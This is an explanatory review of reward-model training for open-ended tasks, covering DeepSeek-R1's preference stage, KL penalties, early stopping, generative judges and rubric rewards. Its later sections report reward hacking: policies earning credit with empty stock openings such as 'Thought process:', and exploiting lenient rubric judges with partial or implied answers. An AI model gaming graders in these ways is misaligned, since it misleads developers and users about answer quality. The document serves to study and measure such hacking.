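| IFEval | Programs that check instructions | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
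| AIME 2024 | Known answers | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| Codeforces rating | Test cases | 1,746 | 2,029 | 1,134 |

The final stage raised scores by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, compared with 6.3 and 2.4 for the preceding supervised stage, which used 800,000 examples. Dev3 had trailed V3 on both benchmarks, but R1 scored higher than V3 on both. By these measures, the final stage improved answers to open-ended requests much more than the supervised stage had.

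The figures cover all 1,700 steps, so they do not isolate the preference training. A rough comparison is the earlier training between Dev1 and Dev2, when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with only rule-based and language rewards. AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8, and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. If the first 1,300 steps of the final stage had similarly small effects, most of the later gain came from the last 400. But Dev3 started from different training data and might have responded differently. DeepSeek published an ablation, a test that removes one part of the training to measure its effect, for the language reward but not for the preference training. Running both benchmarks on the model from step 1,300 would have largely separated the effect of the last 400 steps from that of the earlier ones.

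Another problem is that the tests closely resemble the reward. V3 labelled the preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward model learned to predict judgements made under much the same instructions as the benchmark's. GPT-4 Turbo scored the tests, but it and V3 may favour some of the same formats and tones. Both the reward and the test scores were also based only on the final text.

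The shared prompt format by itself seems to have contributed little to the gains. If it had been the main cause, scores should have risen more on ArenaHard than on AlpacaEval. ArenaHard rose by fewer percentage points, though it also had less room to improve. Converting the scores to odds allows for that and shows similar increases, with R1's odds of winning a comparison 4.3 times Dev3's on AlpacaEval and 3.9 times on ArenaHard. A style that judge models score highly could still have raised the results on both benchmarks.

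IFEval uses programs, not a judge model, to test whether an answer follows instructions such as a required format. R1 gained 5.2 points on it but still scored below V3. DeepSeek attributes the gain to instruction-following data in the last supervised and reinforcement learning stages. R1 thus became somewhat better at meeting explicit requirements, but this is weak evidence of how much of the AlpacaEval gain human readers would notice.

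### Votes from people

DeepSeek's evidence from human readers comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the ranking with style control, which tries to separate the effects of length, formatting and tone from the effect of content. Style control matters here because R1's training might have rewarded bullet points.

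The result makes it unlikely that R1 scored highly only because models judged its answers. R1 would probably not have tied for first place if the last 400 steps had badly damaged its answers in ways ordinary users notice.

But the votes apply only to the finished model. DeepSeek reports no Arena result for Dev3, an internal model, so the ranking cannot show how the preference training affected R1's position. Arena users also submit mathematics and coding problems, on which R1 was already strong before the last stage. A statistical correction for style also does not help with errors that voters miss. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved many wrong answers even though they had money at stake.

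### Why the number of steps may have mattered more than the KL penalty

R1's training also had a KL penalty, the other usual way to limit reward hacking. DeepSeek does not compare its effect with that of stopping after 400 steps. An inference from the published formulas and settings suggests that the penalty was too weak to do much and that the short schedule was the main limit on reward hacking.

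DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001. For each answer it estimated the divergence as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1.$$

GRPO includes this term directly in the objective that it differentiates. For an answer that has become more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty's pull on the log-probability is

$$0.001\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right),$$

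which never exceeds 0.001. The answer with bullet points in the earlier example had an advantage of 1.73 pushing the other way.

Those two numbers exaggerate the imbalance, because the pushes within a group partly cancel. A simplified policy that only chooses whether to use bullet points gives a fairer comparison. Suppose the reference model uses them in a quarter of its answers, the reward model always scores them slightly higher, and nothing else affects the score. Once only a small share $\varepsilon$ of answers lacks them, a group of sixteen produces an average push of about $3.87\,\varepsilon$ towards bullet points. The penalty pulls back with a force of about 0.00075. The two balance when

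$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{0.00075}{3.87}\approx 0.0002.$$

The penalty would stop the policy from changing further only when about one answer in 5,000 still lacked bullet points. Until then, the number of updates would be the main limit on the change. Real answers differ in many other ways, so a real policy would change more slowly and less completely, but a coefficient of this size would still do little to counter a consistent bias.

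Replacing the reference model every 400 steps loosened the penalty further. If DeepSeek counted from the start of the final stage, it replaced the model at step 1,600, after 300 steps of preference training. Any bias the policy had learned by then would have become part of the new reference, and the penalty would no longer have discouraged it.

Clipping was also loose. In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set GRPO's clip ratio to 10, so the probability of a rewarded answer could grow elevenfold before clipping took effect. The final stage probably used the same value, since DeepSeek kept most of the first stage's settings.

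Stopping training early limits how far the policy moves, whatever the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If R1's training followed the same pattern, stopping at 400 steps instead of 700 would have reduced the divergence by about two-thirds.

Stopping at 400 steps may not be safe for other projects, because the effect of each step depends on the learning rate, the number of answers per update and the share of prompts that use a learned reward. With a larger learning rate, 400 steps could move a policy much further than they did in DeepSeek-R1.

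### Stopping when a separate test gets worse

A developer who fixes the number of steps assumes that quality peaks at about the same point in every run. The developer could instead test the policy regularly and stop when its scores fall. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed such a rule in *EvalStop* for cloud services that train models for many customers. The rule stops a run after two consecutive drops on a held-out evaluation, frees the processors and keeps the best saved version.

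The researchers compared EvalStop with stopping at a fixed point, using simulated training runs. In the main test, 60% of the runs with learned rewards reached a peak and then got worse, and the rest kept improving. EvalStop caught 99% of the deteriorating runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were deteriorating. A rule that ended every run with learned rewards halfway, or at 65% of its planned length, caught all the deteriorating runs, but 43% of the runs it stopped would have kept improving. Watching for a plateau in the training loss caught only 38% of the deteriorating runs, since the loss levels off in healthy runs as well.

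These figures depend on how Zhang and colleagues built the simulator. They modelled the deteriorating runs on the curves that Gao and colleagues had published and added random noise to the scores. With much more noise, EvalStop caught only 70% of the deteriorating runs. Less frequent testing reduced the savings, from 24% of the planned computing with a test after every 5% of a run to less than 1% with a test after every 30%. The rule still needs testing on real training runs, which Zhang and colleagues call the main missing validation.

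For writing and advice, the harder problem is finding a suitable evaluation. EvalStop assumes that the held-out score reflects true quality. If DeepSeek had used ArenaHard, the score might have kept rising after people began to like the answers less, because the reward model had learned from verdicts similar to ArenaHard's. Codeforces scores would have shown damage to coding but not to poems.

Human comparisons would suit the purpose better, and relatively few would be needed. A win rate based on 400 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Testing six versions of the model this way would take 2,400 judgements, far fewer than the 66,000 pairs that V3 labelled. Human comparisons would not detect errors that people overlook, but they could detect a decline that judge models miss.

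### Updating the reward model along with the policy

The reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and early stopping does not correct this. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the reward model reliable by retraining it without new human labels.

Their method alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Then the old and new versions of the policy answer another set of prompts. Shi and colleagues treat the new version's answer as the better one, but discard pairs in which the existing reward model scores the old answer much higher. They train the reward model on the remaining pairs, mixed with some of the earlier data.

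The policy and the reward model each had 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the policy's answers on the same two benchmarks that DeepSeek used.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Three rounds of DPO, fixed reward model | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Two rounds of DPO, reward model updated in between | 54.1 | 38.4 |

The policy trained with the updated reward model did better than the one trained with the fixed reward model, even though it trained on a third fewer prompts. Part of its advantage on ArenaHard may come from length, because its answers there were 17% longer than the original model's, while the other policy's were slightly shorter. The AlpacaEval score adjusts for length, so the gain there is more convincing. The updated reward model also helped to train a different policy, which suggests that it had learned more than the patterns in the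 first policy's answers.

The weak point is the assumption that the newer answer is better. Suppose the original reward model slightly favours bullet points and the first round of training makes them more common. Shi and colleagues' labels then train the reward model to prefer the newer answers, which contain more bullet points, so its bias could grow. The filter is unlikely to prevent this because it relies on the same biased reward model, which Shi and colleagues also use to choose the best version of the policy in each round. The loop therefore includes no outside judgement that could correct a shared mistake, unlike Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, which collected new human comparisons.

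On a separate test of reward models, the average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 98.2%. The method helped most where one answer is objectively better, and there was little sign of improvement on matters of taste.

The experiment also did not show that updating the reward model makes long training safe. Each round used roughly 20,000 prompts in batches of 128, so the two rounds together came to only about 310 updates. A second cycle brought further gains, but Shi and colleagues started that cycle from the original versions of both models. They warn that overoptimization may occur if the process continues without limit.

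DeepSeek could have updated its reward model by having V3 compare answers from the latest policy. Those labels would have covered the new kinds of text the policy was writing, but they would still have reflected V3's preferences. Retraining the reward model repeatedly would also have been expensive, because it had the same architecture as R1.

In the conclusion of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek explains that it ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing because dependable reward models for them are hard to build. It hopes that a robust reward model will remove this limit. For complex tasks without a reliable reward, it writes, "scaling up pure RL methods remains an open challenge".

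## 2025–2026: rubrics and written judgements in place of one learned score

DeepSeek ended R1's preference training after 400 steps because it expected the model to exploit the reward models in a longer run. A better reward should allow a longer run. In the illustrative example of Gao and colleagues' formula, a modest improvement in the reward model roughly doubled the distance a policy could move before quality fell. Since 2025, several teams have tried to improve the reward by replacing the single learned score with a judgement that people can read.

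Some developers use a generative reward model, a judge model that writes an assessment before giving the score used in training. Others use a rubric reward, a score built from a judge model's verdicts on a list of written criteria. An ordinary reward model can give higher scores to answers with bullet points, although nobody chose that preference or can find it in the parameters. If a judge model instead checks whether an answer names the right dose and warns about side effects, bullet points alone should not raise the score, and a developer can look up any verdict they doubt.

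However, GRPO uses only the final score, and the judge model's written reasons may not explain it. The judge could praise a poem's imagery but give it a high mark mainly for its length. Written assessments also predate 2025. DeepSeek-V3 wrote them when it labelled R1's preference pairs, but DeepSeek then trained an ordinary reward model to predict the verdicts. The newer methods instead have the judge model assess the policy's latest answers during reinforcement learning.

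### DeepSeek-GRM

Three months after R1, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published a generative reward model called DeepSeek-GRM (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). They built its main version on Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Given a request and one or more answers, DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles, or criteria suited to that request. It then writes a critique of the answers and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10, and a program extracts the scores from the text.

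An early experiment showed that the choice of principles matters. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% of the time with principles it had written itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when the team kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. The team had to know the correct verdicts to make that selection, so 77.8% indicates what accuracy could be if a model were able to write good principles itself.

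Liu and colleagues trained the model to do so in two stages. In the first, they had existing models write judgements of answers whose ranking was already known. They discarded judgements that got the ranking wrong and examples that were always judged correctly, then trained DeepSeek-GRM on the rest by SFT. For some examples they revealed the best answer in advance, and the resulting critiques sometimes left out the reasoning needed to identify it.

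The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. When the model compared several answers, it received a reward of 1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. This made judging a task with a rule-based reward, since a program can compare scores with labels. But the reward measures agreement with the labels, so it also reinforces any mistakes in them.

DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times. Each attempt may produce different principles, and an answer's final score is the sum of its scores from all attempts. With 32 attempts, totals can range from 32 to 320, so answers that would tie at 8 out of 10 in a single attempt can get different totals. DeepSeek-GRM can also use a "meta" reward model to estimate whether each written judgement is sound, then add up only the scores from the better half.

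The team compared these versions with an ordinary reward model built on the same base model and trained on compatible data. The table gives accuracy on four sets of answers with known rankings.

| Reward model | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one learned score | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
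| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM's written judgements scored higher on average, but the ordinary reward model did better on both PPE sets, including the one where correctness can be checked. The ordinary model, which gives a single number, did well on some kinds of comparison and badly on others, while DeepSeek-GRM performed more evenly across them.

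In the published results, going from one sampled judgement to 32 raised average accuracy only from 67.9% to 71.0%. The gain could be much larger if the model's errors were random and independent. Suppose one answer deserves half a point more than another, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One judgement would then rank the two correctly about 59% of the time, and the sum of 32 judgements would do so about 91% of the time. Most of the model's errors therefore probably recur in every judgement, and such errors are more dangerous in reinforcement learning than random ones.

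The meta reward model helped more, but it is an ordinary reward model with one learned score, so a policy trained against the filtered total could learn to exploit its errors too. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their main results measure judging accuracy, and they list use in reinforcement learning as future work. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on preference pairs barely predicted how well the resulting policy wrote.

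Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, identify another problem with training a judge only on its verdicts. A careful critique and a careless one earn the same reward if they pick the same answer. Training on one subject can also make a judge less accurate on another. In their experiments, training a judge on mathematics cut its accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.9% to 68.9%. They trained separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from its own outputs to match a teacher's token probabilities. The combined judge scored about 5% higher on average than one trained on mixed data. All three subjects have fairly firm standards, so the result doesn't show whether the method would help with judging stories.

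### Pairwise judging of creative writing

A score from 1 to 10 works poorly for stories because a competent policy may write sixteen that all deserve an 8. *Writing-Zero* (2025) has the judge compare them instead. It first trains a generative reward model for creative writing that reads two pieces, sets out principles, criticises both and chooses one. It then trains the writing model with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). For each prompt, BRPO takes one of the policy's own answers as a temporary reference and rewards the others according to how they compare with it, so nobody has to supply a reference story.

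The aim is to give writing the kind of reward that works in mathematics. The verdicts resemble a rule-based reward because a story either beats the reference or loses to it. But the policy writes the reference and another model judges which story is better, whereas a mathematical reference answer is correct and stays the same throughout training.

A moving reference improves with the policy, so the judge can still find differences between stories that would all earn full marks on a fixed scale. But comparisons within a group cannot penalize a fault that every member shares. If every story ends with a sunrise, the sunrise does not affect which story wins, so training does not discourage it. Comparing the stories with those of an older model or a human author could reveal the habit.

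### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric fixes the criteria for each prompt before the policy answers, whereas written principles still leave the judge to choose the criteria during each judgement. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions.

Language models wrote nearly all the rubrics, GPT-4o for medicine and OpenAI's o3-mini for science. Each model received a question and its reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria, marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, so recommending this amount is an essential criterion. Other criteria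 require the formula behind the dose and a reason for correcting only part of the deficit. If the reference dose were wrong, training with this rubric would teach the policy to repeat the error.

A science example shows a different weakness: its question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence on another part of the question, so o3-mini had to devise most of the criteria. One of them, marked as important, requires an explanation of how immulcifiers modify solubility. An answer that pointed out the unknown word and asked what it meant could lose marks under that criterion.

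To turn a rubric into a reward, the judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Let $c_j$ be 1 if it meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight. The reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An ordinary rule-based reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. Rubrics can also be useful where such a check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that penalizes spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss.

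Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. They also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, which complicates the argument for rubrics. The rubric guides the judge, but the final reward is again a single number, and nobody can see how much each criterion contributed to it.

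The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results below are for a version trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The scores are for 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
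| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a bare rating, a rubric alone added 8.1 points, a reference answer alone added 7.8, and the two together added 12.0. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method clearly beat training with a reference answer, but the gap between them is only 0.3 points. The figures do support the idea that a judge needs something specific to compare answers against, and that a rubric and a good example answer supply much of the same information.

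SFT on expert answers finished last, but this may be only weak evidence against DeepSeek's reliance on example answers. HealthBench scores answers on whether they cover listed points, which is what reinforcement learning with rubrics trains a policy to do. SFT might have scored better on a different kind of benchmark.

No people judged the policies' answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded the HealthBench results, so any habit that misled it in training could have raised the final score too. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, are safer evidence because the correct answers are known. There the best rubric method beat training with bare ratings by about 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Medicine and science also have facts that a rubric can list, and Gunjal and colleagues didn't test creative writing.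 Their runs lasted 300 steps, fewer than R1's 400, so they don't show whether rubrics make long training safe.

### An error that no criterion mentions

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn at home, and the rubric has five criteria whose weights add up to 8. The answer should recommend cooling the burn under running water (weight 3), explain when to see a doctor (2), advise a loose, clean covering (1), warn against ice (1) and suggest removing nearby jewellery (1).

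One answer meets all five criteria but adds that a course of antibiotics will prevent a scar, which is false. No criterion concerns antibiotics, so the answer scores

$$\frac{3+2+1+1+1}{8}=1.0.$$

Another answer is accurate throughout but forgets the jewellery. It scores

$$\frac{3+2+1+1+0}{8}=0.875.$$

Training therefore favours the answer with the false claim. The gap is only 0.125, but in a group of only these two kinds of answer, GRPO's rescaling would make it count as much as the gap between right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem.

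One repair is to add a criterion that the answer contain no false claims, say with weight 3. The total becomes 11, and the accurate answer scores 10/11, or 0.91. The other answer scores 8/11, or 0.73, if the judge detects the false claim, and 1.0 if it doesn't. Training then favours the accurate answer on average only if the judge detects the false claim more than a third of the time, and the policy can lower that rate by learning to make the kinds of false claim the judge tends to miss. The new criterion also loses part of the appeal of rubrics, because the judge has to make an open-ended assessment of the whole answer instead of checking for one stated fact.

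The published experiments don't show that anyone has solved this. Gunjal and colleagues found that the policy did worse with the same four general criteria for every prompt, one of which asked for correct information, than with rubrics written for each question. Removing all the pitfalls from the specific rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The team suggests that models struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make. A judge that gives one overall rating can react to an unlisted error, which may partly explain why that version worked better than the weighted fraction.

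Judge models also miss errors that the rubric does list, especially those that involve counting. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give the judge a Python interpreter, so that it can run a program to check a word limit or a required phrase. Their rubrics separate hard rules, which an answer meets or fails, from principles such as vividness, which earn between 0 and 100. An answer that meets $h$ hard rules and averages $\bar p$ on the principles scores

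$$S=h+\frac{\bar p}{101}.$$

The second part is always below 1, so vivid writing can't make up for a broken rule. For the poem that had to end in "was tentacles all along", the rubric might have two hard rules, one for the ending and one for brevity. A dull poem that obeys both and averages 40 on the principles gets about 2.40. A fine poem that averages 95 but breaks only the ending rule gets about 1.94. Among poems that obey both rules, the ranking still depends entirely on the judge's taste.

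Liu and Wang also questioned how models learn to write rubrics. Many systems derive the criteria from the differences between a preferred and a rejected answer, which can overlook a requirement that both answers meet or both fail. Their system derives them from the request alone. When they trained the rubric writer further to produce rubrics that scored the preferred answer higher, its accuracy on preference pairs rose, but its rubrics became less faithful to the task. They also found that a more accurate reward model did not always produce a better policy.

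### Self-critique in Kimi K2

Most of these experiments used small models, but a much larger example is Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters and was released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2025. Moonshot's technical report describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for open-ended requests, in which K2 is both the policy and the judge. K2 first learned to judge by training on preference data during SFT. In reinforcement learning, the policy wrote several answers to each request, and the judge compared them in pairs, using several sets of written rubrics.

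One set stated the general qualities Moonshot wanted from an assistant, and another, written by its staff, covered particular kinds of request. A third, meant to prevent reward hacking, banned such things as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer was good. Rules like these can stop exploits that a developer already knows about, but they don't cover new ones.

Moonshot also kept updating the judge during training, using the policy's answers to tasks with checkable results. Shi and colleagues' method, in which the policy and the reward model trained each other, had no such outside evidence. But Moonshot's evidence came from tasks like mathematics, so it relied on the judge's improvement there carrying over to subjective requests. In its report, Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous.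 K2's benchmark scores reflect its whole training, so they don't show how much the self-critique contributed.

### Rubrics from about a hundred expert judgements

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at Vanguard, an American investment company, tried to base a rubric on a small amount of expert time. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the user's meaning and naming the key people or things, and a judge model applied them during training. The full reward combined the judge's marks with a score for the documents found.

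The team tested the method on Natural Questions, a public set of questions with known answers. The main measure was how often one of the top three search results contained the answer.

| Method | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on hits and misses only | 68.0% |
| Trained on a graded search score | 71.9% |
| Trained on a graded search score and the expert rubric | 74.0% |

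The paper's headline gain of 6 points is relative to training on hits and misses, which made searches worse than not rewriting the questions at all. Compared with no rewriting, training with the rubric improved results by 2.1 points. The bottom two rows differ only in the reward, so the rubric still seems to have helped.

A common argument for detailed rewards is that they leave GRPO with fewer groups of equal rewards. In this experiment, the graded search score raised the share of groups with differing rewards from 6.5% under the hit-or-miss scheme to 41.4%, but the trained policy did no better than the original questions. Differences between rewards produce updates, and those updates are useful only if the differences reflect quality.

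People helped design the reward in this project, but Bansal and colleagues judged the outcome using only search statistics and two judge models not used in training. Both models preferred the results with the rubric. The task is also less subjective than the paper's title suggests. The search score relied on known answers throughout training, and a developer working on financial advice or fiction wouldn't have those answers.

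### Adding criteria during training

None of the results so far shows a policy improving for much longer than R1's 400 steps. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and Microsoft Research, addresses this limit. The team first used a fixed rubric to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short fiction. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

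Another trial trained policies on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on the chosen criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Too much training on one criterion can therefore make stories worse, even when the criterion is sensible and the judge applies it as intended.

Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, which compares the policy's stories in pairs. For criterion $m$, a story's reward $R^{(m)}$ is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats. When $k$ criteria are in use and $k$ is at least 2, the total reward is

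$$R=\frac{1}{2}R^{(k)}+\frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1}R^{(m)}.$$

The newest criterion always carries half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half, so training strongly rewards improvement on the newest. With 13 criteria, each of the older twelve counts for about 4%. Each group has eight stories, or 28 pairs, so a full set of 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt.

No stronger model is used in training. The method relies on what the researchers call the generation–verification gap, meaning that a model can recognize a better story more reliably than it can write one. To test this, they had the original model choose the best of several stories it had written. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. It is less certain that such a gap exists for hidden factual errors, because readers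 in Wen and colleagues' study missed many of them.

Motwani and colleagues measured how much the growing rubric and the pairwise comparisons each contributed. GPT-5.2 graded all the results below. The win rates are against the original model, which scored 77.0 on the LechMazur writing benchmark.

| Reward | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing v3 win rate | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
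| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Growing rubric, pairwise | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

For fiction, most of the benefit came from comparing stories in pairs. The growing rubric added 4.3 points on FictionBench and 1.1 on Creative Writing v3, but lowered the LechMazur score. The order of the criteria had a much larger effect on Creative Writing v3 than the growing rubric did, with three random orders giving win rates between 51.4% and 72.1%. On FictionBench, all three did at least as well as the original order.

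The results differed for medical conversations, where most of the benefit came from adding criteria gradually. The full method raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for a growing rubric with absolute scores and 8.3% for a fixed rubric. The researchers argue that this is because a judge can give a meaningful absolute score for whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but needs a comparison to judge a plot.

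The longest runs are the strongest evidence that training can continue. With the growing rubric, the win rate on FictionBench kept rising to about 75% at step 1,300, while policies trained with the fixed rubric levelled off early at 55% to 65%. The growing rubric also kept the policy's writing more varied. Adding a KL penalty, the usual restraint on reward hacking, also suppressed the improvement, and the FictionBench win rate fell to 50.5%, hardly better than no training.

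For part of the evaluation, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, they would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were responding to differences they could all see.

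But the annotators did not compare the method with a fixed rubric, or stories from step 1,300 with those from step 300. The evidence for both improvements comes from judge models, whose judgements didn't always agree. On Creative Writing v3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time, but rated them slightly lower than the original model's when it used the benchmark's own rubric. A fairly small number of human comparisons between stages of the same run would show whether the extra thousand steps improved the stories for readers.

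The method also depends on a supply of new criteria. Motwani and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. At 100 steps per criterion, their 13 criteria last 1,300 steps. After that, the reward stops changing and the policy trains against a fixed rubric again.

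## 2025–2026: measuring reward hacking under judge models and rubrics

A policy can raise a rubric reward by meeting more of the criteria, or by earning credit for criteria it hasn't met. In July 2025, Zhao, Liu and colleagues showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that very little text can earn this undeserved credit. They asked judge models to compare answers with a known correct one, but submitted only a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought process:" instead of a solution. Many judges, including GPT-4o, often marked these as correct, in the worst cases about 80% of the time.

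The team had noticed this flaw during a training run, when the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only such openings. They fixed their own judge by training it on empty answers labelled wrong, after which it almost never gave such answers credit. But comparing an answer with a reference is about the easiest task for a judge model, and a developer who reads a few answers will soon notice they are empty.

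### Weak and strong training judges

Ordinary answers that fall slightly short of a criterion are harder to catch. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measures how often policies earn credit for them. The Scale AI team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that many projects use as a judge, and another with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI.

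A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The policy never trained on the panel's grades. Using models from three companies makes it less likely that one model's quirks determine the result, though GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as both training judges.

Every 25 steps, the team picked out the criteria for which the training judge gave credit now but had not done so at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject, with each criterion counted by its weight $w$:

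$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

$N$ is 1 if the credit is new, $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and both are otherwise 0.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
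| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

The rise under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of a learned exploit than the level of the rate. A verdict that flips by chance between two checks also counts as new credit, so the rate would be above zero even if the policy had learned no exploit. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters began at about the same rate and showed a similar rise.

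The medical policy trained with the weak judge still ended better than it started. Its rubric score from the panel rose from 25% to 38% at step 250 and then fell to 36%, while the training judge's score kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed a similar pattern.

| Training step | HealthBench score, GPT-4o-mini as judge | HealthBench score, GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
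| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Roughly a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. If a criterion for the burn question in the previous section required advice to see a doctor and the warning signs that call for it, a judge might give full credit for the advice alone. In another third, the judge credited something the answer had only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policies seem to have exploited the same kinds of mistake more often. GPT-5.4 described the mistakes and a smaller model sorted them, so the categories also depend on models' judgement.

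Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. At each check, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The team compares the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers with and without the rubric in those instructions. A small difference means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric much as it does with it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. Under the weak judge, the training reward never indicated when to stop.

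In the same test, the untrained policy scored 75% on the medical prompts, by the panel's verdicts, when its instructions included the rubric. That was about twice the highest score the policy reached without the rubric at any point in training with the weak judge. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but training had to teach it which points to include when they weren't listed.

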